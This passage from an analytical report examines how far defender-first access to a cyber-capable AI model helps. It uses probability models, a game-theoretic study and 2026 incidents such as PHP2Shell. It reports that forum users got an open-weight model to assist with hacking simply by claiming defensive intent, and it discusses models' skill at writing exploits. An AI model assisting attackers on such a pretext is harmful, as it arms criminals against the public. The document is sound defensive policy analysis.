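The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the developer never releases the model. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date.

### A six-month window

Suppose the window lasts six months and attackers need five months on average to get a substitute, so λ is 0.2 per month. These inputs are illustrative. Five months is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for open-weight models, but the lag between release dates is only part of the time an attacker needs.

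If defenders take three months on average, μ is 1/3 and the formula gives 0.625 × 0.959, or about 60%. If they take twelve months, μ is 1/12 and the result is 0.294 × 0.817, or about 24%. Commey's tests use the same range of average deployment times.

A longer window adds little. If the developer never released the model, the two chances would rise only to 63% and 29%, because attackers would usually have a substitute by then anyway. The same figures would apply if the developer released the model to everyone with safeguards that attackers could not break.

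Commey gives an example in which the window barely helps defenders. Defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the window lasts a year. The defenders' chance of finishing first is 11.0%, and an endless window would raise it only to 11.1%.

### Why the timing of the substitute matters

The estimate also depends on how much the attackers' delay varies around its five-month average. If attackers always get their substitute after exactly five months, the release at six months makes no difference, and the chance that defenders finish in time is 1 − e^(−5μ). This is about 81% for defenders who need three months on average and 34% for those who need twelve, compared with 60% and 24% under the exponential assumption.

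The table shows why the exponential figures are lower. It gives the chance that defenders have finished by the time attackers get a substitute or the developer releases the model, whichever comes first.

| When attackers get a substitute | Repairs take 3 months on average | Repairs take 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 28% | 8% |
| After 3 months | 63% | 22% |
| After 5 months | 81% | 34% |
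| After 6 months or later | 86% | 39% |

The faster defenders lose 53 percentage points if a substitute arrives four months early but gain at most five if it arrives late, because the developer releases the model at six months. Early arrivals are common when arrival times are exponentially distributed. With an average of five months, attackers have an 18% chance of getting a substitute in the first month and a 50% chance of having one within three and a half months.

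The table also shows that 60% is an average over cases where a substitute arrives early and cases where it arrives late. The formula describes one repair, but all the defenders face the same attackers, so if a substitute arrives after a month, most of their repairs will be late. A group with 1,000 repairs to make should not count on finishing about 600 of them in time.

A fixed lag is closer than an exponential one to how rival developers catch up, because they need time to train a model. If lags were exponential with an average of five months, only about 20% would fall within the measured range of four to seven months. Glasswing's history also fits a fixed lag of about five months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview at building exploits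 "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview on benchmarks, so the lag was longer for the hardest tasks.

A theft or leak, however, can happen at any time, so a constant rate suits leaks better than a fixed date does. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview, for example, on the day it was announced. One way to combine the two models is to assume that a rival model arrives after exactly five months and that the risk of a leak is constant until then. With 50 recipients who each have a 1% yearly leak rate, the total rate is 0.5 a year, or about 0.042 a month. Replacing λ with that rate and τ with five months gives 75% for the faster defenders and 31% for the slower ones, which are six and three points below the fixed-lag results.

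### Repairs in several steps

The time defenders need isn't exponentially distributed either. An exponential distribution with an average of twelve months implies an 8% chance of finishing in the first month, which is too optimistic for a hospital's medical devices. Commey notes that the total time for a series of tasks is not generally exponential.

We can see the effect by dividing the work into three steps, such as finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix. Each step has its own exponentially distributed time, with a mean of one third of the average total.

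| Average repair time | Steps | Substitute at a random time, 5 months on average | Substitute after exactly 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | One | 60% | 81% |
| 3 months | Three | 56% | 88% |
| 12 months | One | 24% | 34% |
| 12 months | Three | 9% | 13% |

Counting three steps instead of one changes the faster defenders' chance of success by only a few percentage points, but cuts the slower defenders' chance by more than half. Slower defenders succeed only if they finish unusually early, and three unusually quick steps in a row are less likely than one. Commey's formula therefore probably overstates how much early access helps owners who take a year to install fixes.

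The baseline inputs in Commey's paper are also more favorable to defenders than the events of 2026 were. They assume that sophisticated attackers take about a year, on average, to get a substitute and that defenders take 4.8 months to deploy their protection. With a window of 1.72 years, the best-scoring window in that baseline, the formula gives defenders a 72% chance. Changing only the attackers' average wait to five months lowers that chance to 51%.

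### A game between a developer, a defender and an attacker

Commey's formula gives the probability that a given window will work. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how long a window the developer should choose. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond to it. The developer decides how many weeks the defender will have sole access to a new AI model. The defender and an attacker then compete for 48 weekly rounds over one, two or three flaws.

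To repair a flaw, the defender has to detect it, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can skip detection and build an exploit from the patch. A week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched does one unit of damage, and the weekly damage shrinks as more users install the patch.

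Each side can attempt one step on one flaw per week. Its chance of success depends on the AI model it has.

| Step | Weekly chance with Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, to have an exploit ready. The same calculation for the defender, plus one week for shipping, gives 10.2 weeks. The next table applies this method to a single flaw and leaves out attacks built from the patch.

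| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

When both sides move up to the better model, the defender works faster but falls further behind. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. The defender comes out ahead only when the attacker has a weaker model. They mainly conclude that protection depends much more on the gap in capability between the two sides than on the level they share.

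They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but their estimates suggest another cause as well. With GPT-4o, an older model for which they put every rate at 12% or lower, the defender would finish in about 35 weeks and the attacker in about 39, even though the defender has more steps. The attacker finishes first only with the newer models, because those models' estimated skill at writing exploits has grown faster than their skill at writing and testing patches. If the next generation improved more at patching than at writing exploits, giving it to both sides at once could help defenders.

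### A window of 24 weeks

The researchers solved the full game by working backwards from the last round, finding each side's best choice at every point. They compared releasing GPT-4o to both sides with releasing Mythos Preview to both. The attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's total loss hardly changed.

In the two-flaw case, the developer's best choice was to give Mythos Preview to the defender alone for 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this lowered the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, the same level as with GPT-4o. It also reduced the defender's loss by 3.48 units, roughly the damage from three and a half weeks of attacks on an entirely unpatched flaw. About three quarters of the 13.22-unit loss under public release remained.

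With one flaw, the best window was much shorter. Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of the models' abilities 150 times. The median best window was 12 weeks, and in 80% of runs it was between 9 and 15 weeks. Some period of early access was the best choice in 95% of runs for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each of the three earlier generations.

The attacker in the game can also build exploits by studying patches. With one flaw, at most 21% of the attacker's exploits came from patches, but with two flaws up to 54% did, because the attacker could work on one flaw while the defender patched the other. If all users installed patches within about 16 days, the attacker stopped studying patches.

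### How far to trust the 24 weeks

The weekly success rates are a language model's estimates, not observations of people finding or fixing flaws. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to five instances of GPT-5.1, each playing a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and averaged their estimates. Because all five were the same model, they are likely to share the same mistakes, so the spread among their estimates probably understates the uncertainty.

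Tests on real software suggest that some of the rates are far off. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance of building an exploit from a patch in a week. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on Firefox's JavaScript engine, it built exploits from 44% of the fixes in about 12 hours. Landolt and colleagues found that this rate had little effect on their results, because an attacker who is slow at one route can take the other.

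The estimates for defenders matter more, and they look optimistic. In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview detects a flaw and ships a patch in about ten weeks. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May, at most 39% had been fixed after more than five months. In the game, a better AI model raises the defender's chances at every step except shipping, but real maintainers still have to read the reports and judge the patches themselves.

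Users in the game also install patches too quickly. The researchers used a report that put the average time to fix a flaw at about 63 days, but they set 63 days as the time by which *every* user has the patch. Since users in the game install it at a steady pace, the average user has it after about 35 days. The game also leaves out machines that never get the patch, which made up much of the long-term exposure in the Qualys records.

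The researchers could solve the game only for up to three flaws, because the number of possible situations grows so quickly with each extra flaw. The best window doubled between one flaw and two, so it could be very different from 24 weeks for a real backlog of thousands.

In the game, the attacker gets no substitute during the window, so a developer that holds back Mythos Preview for 24 weeks keeps the attacker at the level of Opus 4.6 throughout. But measured lags start at about four months, or 17 weeks, so a substitute could arrive before the 24 weeks end. A 24-week window starting on 7 April would have ended on 22 September, 39 days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The 12-week window for a single flaw would have ended well before that announcement, so this objection applies mainly to the longer window.

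The game's rules also nearly guarantee the finding that early access beats public release. An attacker with a better model can always skip turns to match a weaker attacker, so a better model never makes the attacker worse off, and holding it back never hurts the defender. Only the penalty for delay keeps the best window from lasting all 48 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that penalty. They set it at 0.05 units a week, partly because that value puts the best window between zero and 48 weeks, so the 24-week result depends on their choice.

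Some of their simplifications work in the other direction. The attacker in the game cares only about doing damage and loses nothing by attacking, so a real one would probably attack less. But the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw and time each patch accordingly, which no real defender can do. The researchers say that the game identifies a good strategy rather than a precise number of days.

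### Whom a restriction delays

Both calculations concern the defenders a developer chooses to give access. The restriction also delays everyone else, which includes most defenders, such as small companies and volunteer maintainers. Commey therefore asks who will find a way around the restriction first. Well-funded attackers have more ways to get a substitute than a small hospital's IT department does.

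To compare the groups, Commey adds up how long each is expected to have the capability while the original remains restricted, counting later years for less. For a group that obtains substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the total is

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

where ρ (rho) is the yearly discount rate. *A* always increases with λ. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than the excluded defenders get exactly when

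λS > λD

where λS is the attackers' rate and λD is the excluded defenders' rate.

Commey's baseline sets λS at 0.95 a year and λD at 0.70. With a discount rate of 0.35, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access, and excluded defenders get 1.90. The next table uses the same rates to show what immediate release would change after one year. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money and would use a powerful model only if it were easy to get.

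| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | What immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 12.6 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Excluded defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Release helps the excluded defenders more than the sophisticated attackers, but it helps the opportunistic attackers most. Restriction is therefore not necessarily a mistake when λS > λD. A developer may be unable to keep a capability from a foreign intelligence service for long but still keep it from thousands of petty criminals. The comparison between defenders and sophisticated attackers can also reverse if the attackers get more use out of the model. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps the attackers slightly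 more because the model is five times as useful to them.

The case against restriction is clearest when the attacker is an intelligence service that already has an equivalent model, because withholding another does not weaken that service. Restriction is then justified only if the other misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose by not having the model.

Nobody has measured λS or λD. The events of 2026 suggest that one part of the comparison is simpler than in Commey's version, which assumes that attackers and defenders get their substitutes independently. When a company publishes an open-weight model, both can download it the same day, so any difference comes from how soon they can start using it. Moonshot recommends running its open-weight Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors, which a criminal group with money might rent sooner than a volunteer maintainer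 could. Before such a release, attackers willing to steal or use false accounts have ways to get a model that law-abiding defenders do not.

### Four ways to release a model

Commey uses these quantities to compare four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its total benefits minus the expected harm from attacks and any lasting loss from releasing weights that nobody can take back. Commey calculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, then did so again with wider ranges for each input.

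| Policy | Best in the main ranges | Best in the wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are the share of combinations in which each policy scored highest, not the probability that the policy is right, and they depend on which values Commey chose to try. Controlled access, for example, won 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Of the 642 wins for the defender-first window, 118 were near ties.

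Controlled access won more often when opportunistic misuse was higher, taking 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of that range and 38.2% in the highest. It won less often when attackers found substitutes quickly, with its share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Open weights with safeguards did best when many independent defenders could each add something useful. The safeguards deter some casual misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them.

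Anthropic's 2026 policy does not exactly match any of the four, so the 31.3% for the defender-first window is not a score for Glasswing. Commey's defender-first window ends when the developer publishes the model's weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model. Anthropic kept its weights private and gave the public a version with cyber safeguards. Keeping the weights private avoids the permanent loss of control that counts against open weights in Commey's scores, but it also prevents outside defenders from running and adapting the model themselves.

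### Deadlines and queues

Both 2026 models assume that defenders work at the same speed however much time they have. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives a reason to doubt this. It models how long a public body should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. The maker decides when to release the patch, and typically takes longer than is best for society. It works faster when the secrecy period is shorter, so the best deadline is tighter than it would be if the maker's speed were fixed. A longer period also does not always lead to a better patch.

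The same could happen during an access window. Suppose defenders take three months on average to finish with a six-month window, but relax and take six months with a twelve-month window. If substitutes arrive after five months on average, Commey's formula gives 60% for the shorter window and 45% for the longer one. The size of this effect is invented, and overworked volunteers may not be able to speed up at all. But a developer that extends a window because repairs are late could delay them further.

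The number of flaws that defenders find also affects how quickly they can fix them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repairs as a queue, in which reports wait for a team that can handle a limited number at a time. In the model, new flaws keep replacing those the team has fixed, and an overloaded team gets worse at judging which reports are urgent.

A simple version of such a queue shows how a defender's repair time can grow from three months to twelve. Suppose that a team fixes 10 flaws a month in the order they arrive. If it receives 15 a month, it has a backlog of 30 after six months, and a new report has to wait three months. If a better AI model doubles the reports to 30 a month, the backlog after six months is 120 and the wait is twelve months. The team still fixes 10 flaws a month, but it is much less likely to repair a newly reported flaw before attackers catch up.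 It can avoid this delay for the most serious flaws by fixing them first, if it can still identify them.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also finds that the slower of the two defensive steps, discovery or patching, limits protection, so speeding up the other may achieve very little. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching until discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits then grows without limit. Patching was the bottleneck for the open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports, so help with reviewing and shipping patches would do more for them than a stronger discovery tool.

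### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the six-month example with one assumption changed at a time. The baseline assumes exponentially distributed times and a substitute that takes five months on average.

| Change | Repairs take 3 months on average | Repairs take 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Substitute takes 4 months on average | 55% | 22% |
| Substitute takes 7 months on average | 66% | 27% |
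| Window lasts 12 months | 62% | 28% |
| Substitute takes exactly 5 months | 81% | 34% |
| Repairs take half as long | 76% | 40% |

The difference between the two columns is larger than almost any change within them. Researchers have focused mostly on uncertainty about the lag. Varying the average lag between four and seven months changes the result by 11 points for the faster defenders and 5 for the slower ones. Doubling the window adds 2 to 4 points. Halving the repair time adds about 16 points in both columns, as much as doubling both the window and the time attackers need.

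At least for fast defenders, the spread of the substitute's possible arrival dates matters more than the exact average. A developer can make early arrivals less likely by securing the model against theft, but this does little for an owner who needs a year to install a fix.

Landolt and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. When they varied the success rates in their game, those for patch testing and patch writing had the most effect on successful attacks and the defender's losses, ahead of the attacker's skill at writing exploits. Commey's comparison of policies adds two inputs that the head-start formula leaves out, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access. Varying either one changed the winning policy at least as often as varying the attackers' speed did.

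Repair time is also among the least known inputs. In the formula, it covers the whole time from a defender's first use of the model to a tested fix running on the machines at risk, and Commey lists it among six quantities that remain unmeasured.

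## Attacks and incidents after strong open-weight models appeared

Nobody has measured most of the quantities that determine how much a head start helps defenders, but the second half of 2026 provided a rough test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The weights of GLM-5.3 followed at the end of August. If keeping Mythos Preview from the public had been preventing many attacks, some of those attacks should have occurred once attackers could download a similar model.

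### What people predicted in April

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects warnings prompted by Anthropic's Mythos Preview to show how alarmed people had been. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it warned that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model would give attackers zero-days for nearly all software, and predicted "chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

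Lambert had taken the other side in the spring, arguing in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open-weight models kept pace with closed ones on well-known benchmarks but could not match them as agents working on varied problems. He conceded that a Mythos-level open model was a harder case than earlier scares, such as the one over GPT-4, whose dangers were more hypothetical.

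Lambert later called the warnings a falsifiable prediction. But none of them included a date or a number of attacks, so it is hard to name an outcome that would have refuted them.

By June, Epoch AI noted, sceptics were pointing out that the launch of GPT-5.5, which had comparable test scores, had been uneventful. That comparison is weak because OpenAI could still cut off anyone who misused GPT-5.5. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to mean that its agencies no longer thought anyone could keep the capability from attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also thought that denying attackers access had become the wrong focus, but considered the danger serious because attackers could now look for zero-days in private.

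### The argument that an open Mythos would have been tolerable

More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. His reasons were that GLM-5.3 had reached the capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and that there was little public evidence of harm. He expected that an accidental release would have led to more incidents, but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends.

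The argument works only if GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview at whatever would have caused the disaster, and GLM-5.3 still trailed on benchmarks. The difference may not matter for attacks on people who are slow to update Firefox, because GLM-5.3 can already build those exploits. But it matters a great deal for harder targets such as Chrome, which Epoch AI's researchers could not get GLM-5.3 to exploit. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what criminals would have done with a model that could exploit Chrome.

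Lambert's critics cannot rely too heavily on this gap, because Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic thought it had closed by late September. Anyone who agrees with them has to accept Lambert's premise.

Lambert also assumed that software was about as exposed in April as in September. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. An accidental release in April would have given attackers the model before most of those repairs. In support of Lambert's assumption, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unfixed, so how much safer software had become by September depends on the software.

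A month is also a short time to look for harm, since a theft like the one at Trenchant can go unnoticed for more than two years.

### PHP2Shell

In the third week of October, so many critical flaws became public that people online named the month Black October. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, the first flaw could cause PHP to leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. On servers that run PHP inside Apache, an attacker could use this to run their own code without logging in. The second flaw could make PHP use memory that belonged to an earlier visitor's request.

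Defenders had known of the memory problem since 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer noticed the first signs while repairing something else after an audit. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit the problem but could not find a way to do it. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions, and the team, which made decisions by consensus, repeatedly started and stopped work. The Foundation called the delay a "structural failure".

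The memory problem became urgent when researchers using AI showed that attackers could exploit it. The Foundation had helped to scan PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but the decisive reports came in August. The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August it reported a way to take over servers through the memory problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to attack on 24 August. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026).

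Three teams had traced attacks to the same mistake within 13 days, using models from at least two companies. Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme, so those two searches may have been similar. Even so, the overlap suggests that an attacker with a comparable model had a fair chance of finding the flaw too.

PHP planned to publish the fix on 22 October, but news of it leaked two days early. The table combines the Foundation's account with times from The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). OffSeq and GreyNoise run honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. The Amazon date comes from Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (2026).

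| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the memory problem |
| 17 October | First attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' ID numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:33 | PHP announces that the fix will come out the next day |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq records a request shaped like an exploit |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
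| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list of those that attackers are using |
| 28 October, 05:14 | GreyNoise records the first successful attack on its honeypots |

Silcock reports the Foundation's complaint that two companies had made matters worse. Calif had leaked a video of its exploit, and Chainguard, a software company, had published fixes six hours before the embargo was due to end.

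The early requests were attempts, and OffSeq's decoys cannot show whether they would have worked on a real server. Amazon's date matters most because it is three days before the leak, so somebody may have learned of the flaws from a person involved in preparing the patch, or found them independently. PHP spent 71 days on the fix and, if Amazon is right, released it four days after the first attempts. Releasing it a week earlier would have put it ahead of every attempt these companies recorded.

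Cloudflare then saw attempts rise from thousands in the ten hours before the announcement to tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the following day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Almost none seem to have worked. Most of the exploits posted online failed on modern systems because these load parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack by 22 October.

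Skilled defenders got further. The startup Tolmo built an exploit in less than a day, and VulnCheck found a way around the memory protection. The head of the security company Trail of Bits described an unreleased exploit that worked on ordinary server settings, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

By 28 October GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts on its honeypots and two successes, both from the same address. A day later its count of successes had reached six, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Counts of attempts are therefore a very poor measure of damage. Some early reports of damage were also wrong. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement that linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, and the security company Sophos retracted a report of a successful attack.

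In the most serious case, Dream, another security company, reported that a suspected Chinese group had taken full control of 25 servers. The group used PHP2Shell to run commands on firewalls, then used a Linux flaw called Fragnesia to take them over completely. *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reports that two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the exploit chain as AI-assisted.

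The damage most people saw came from owners protecting themselves. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and Silcock lists Wikimedia and much of the UK government among those affected. On 22 October, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services still ran affected versions, while about 1 million ran fixed ones. Many may never get the fix, since in one count 59% of the hosts that revealed their PHP version were running one that PHP no longer supports. Even owners who updated at once had to update again in November, when PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including a gap in its PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

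### The GitLab flaws

GitLab had already dealt with attacks on other flaws in August and September. In October, it fixed two flaws that had the maximum severity score of 10.0. Both were in the component that processes regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. GitLab released the first fix on 12 October and the second on 21 October. The second flaw affected every version since 2014 and let a stranger run code on a company's own GitLab server.

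A researcher known as joaxcar reported both, along with two slightly less severe flaws in the same component in September, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026). It is unclear whether joaxcar used AI, so these flaws are poor evidence of what AI can find, although commentators often list them with PHP2Shell.

GitLab knew of no attacks on the second flaw when it released the fix, but someone tried to use the first against Alpine Linux, a project that makes an operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project tried to update its GitLab server on 13 October but installed the wrong version. A week later, a newly registered account began sending malicious files, which crashed parts of the server eight times. In four of those crashes,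 the attacker got partway through the exploit.

Alpine installed a newer GitLab on 22 October but was still vulnerable, because GitLab had put the fix into the copy of the Ruby programming language that it supplies with its packages, and Alpine used the standard Ruby. Alpine found no proof that the attack had worked but could not rule it out, so it rebuilt the server and reset every password. Alpine would have been exposed to this N-day attack whether or not the attacker had AI.

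### Attackers' use of AI

PHP2Shell is good evidence that defenders can find dangerous flaws with closed models, but there is much less evidence about what attackers do with open-weight ones. In the week of 10 August, Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents, programs that let a model plan and carry out a series of steps, in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Open-source agents can also work with a closed model, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight one. They were not using a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai released those weights about two weeks later.

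The group that took over 25 servers attacked after that release, but an AI-assisted exploit could have come from an open or a closed model. The same is true of a case that became public in December. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe intruders used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent break-ins involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. If the officials are right, AI is already helping people attack some of the best-defended networks. But government-backed spies are the attackers least likely to have needed Z.ai's model.

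Within about a week of the release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, Axios reported. Some only had to tell it that they wanted to protect their own company. However, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware that researchers had seen were not very good. He thought criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but did not yet have the skill.

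Attackers may also have little need for new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote on 16 September that he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. Opportunistic attackers can still get into plenty of systems through flaws that are years old, so they have no reason to pay for a search for new ones. Sanabria expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could carry out a whole attack on its own. GLM-5.2 had already done this occasionally in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, though he assumed the test network had no active defenders.

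If Sanabria is right, early access to a flaw-finding model mostly protects against skilled attackers, at least for now. A company that has not patched a flaw from 2021 is exposed whatever Anthropic does with its models.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is harder to classify. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft has little to do with whether attackers could download a strong model.

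### Counts of exploited flaws

If open-weight models had made attackers much more capable, the number of flaws they exploit should have risen after August. No public count allows a clean comparison of the periods before and after. VulnCheck's total of 495 newly exploited flaws covers January to June. Rapid7's figures cover July to September, and for most of that period only Z.ai and its selected partners had GLM-5.3's weights. Because Rapid7's figures measure how soon attacks began, they also can't be compared with VulnCheck's total.

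A moderate rise would be hard to detect even in perfect data. VulnCheck's total averages 82.5 flaws a month. If attackers begin exploiting each flaw independently of the others, the monthly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 (√82.5). A single month would have to exceed the average by about 18 flaws, or 22%, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The true threshold is probably higher, because one event can set off attacks on several related flaws, which makes real counts vary more.

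A larger rise might still have little to do with attackers' abilities. The number of published flaws grew by 45% in the first half of the year. If it grew by another 45% and attackers exploited the same share, VulnCheck's half-year total of exploited flaws would rise from 495 to about 718, even if attackers had no better tools. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is therefore more informative than the total, but it can fall because defenders publish many minor flaws.

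### Lambert's partial retreat

On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He now described it as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted an unstable period. But he thought the disruption had so far affected only those who run large digital products, and he pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal with one of GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits, for example, would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

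PHP2Shell itself was little reason for Lambert to back away from his position, because defenders found it using closed models. One would expect many emergency patches in a month when defenders search harder for vulnerabilities, even if no attacker has AI.

It does support a different reply to him, though. The flaw was already in PHP in April. If attackers had obtained a model that month as strong as the ones Calif and Wiz used, they might have found the flaw four months before anyone showed PHP's developers how to exploit it. They could have quietly used it against tens of millions of servers while no one was working on a fix.

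That outcome is far from certain. The earlier scan with Mythos had not led to a fix, and most attackers in October failed even though they could study the patch. The group that Dream found succeeded, so an accidental release in April would probably have helped skilled spies long before it helped ordinary criminals. Some of the harm might have stayed secret, an outcome that fits neither Wiblin's disaster nor Lambert's "more or less fine".

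### The missing comparison

If there are few disasters, that could mean the head start worked or that the danger was never as great as people feared. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a quiet autumn could settle. Suppose that three explanations are equally likely at first, and that each gives a certain chance *q* of seeing no disaster by December. After a quiet autumn, the probability of explanation *i* is

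*q*ᵢ / (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)

| Explanation | Chance of a quiet autumn | Probability after a quiet autumn |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was great and the head start removed most of it | 80% | 42% |
| The danger was great and the head start did little | 20% | 11% |
| People overstated the danger | 90% | 47% |

The quiet autumn is strong evidence against the explanation that the danger was great and the head start barely reduced it. It does little to distinguish between the other two explanations, over which Anthropic's supporters and Lambert disagree. Slow detection would weaken this evidence and leave the probabilities closer to their starting values. If half of all disasters stayed hidden until the following year, the chances of an apparently quiet autumn under the three explanations would be 90%, 60% and 95%, and the probabilities of the explanations would end up at 37%, 24% and 39%.

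A wave of attacks would also have been ambiguous, because the head start could have failed or could have prevented something worse. People also disagree about whether the autumn of 2026 was quiet, given the break-ins at US agencies.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing programs that defenders searched during early access with similar ones that they did not. Suppose that attackers exploited 10 flaws in each group in the months before GLM-5.3's release, and in the same number of months afterwards exploited 12 in the searched programs and 18 in the others. The estimated effect of the early search would be

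(12 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −6

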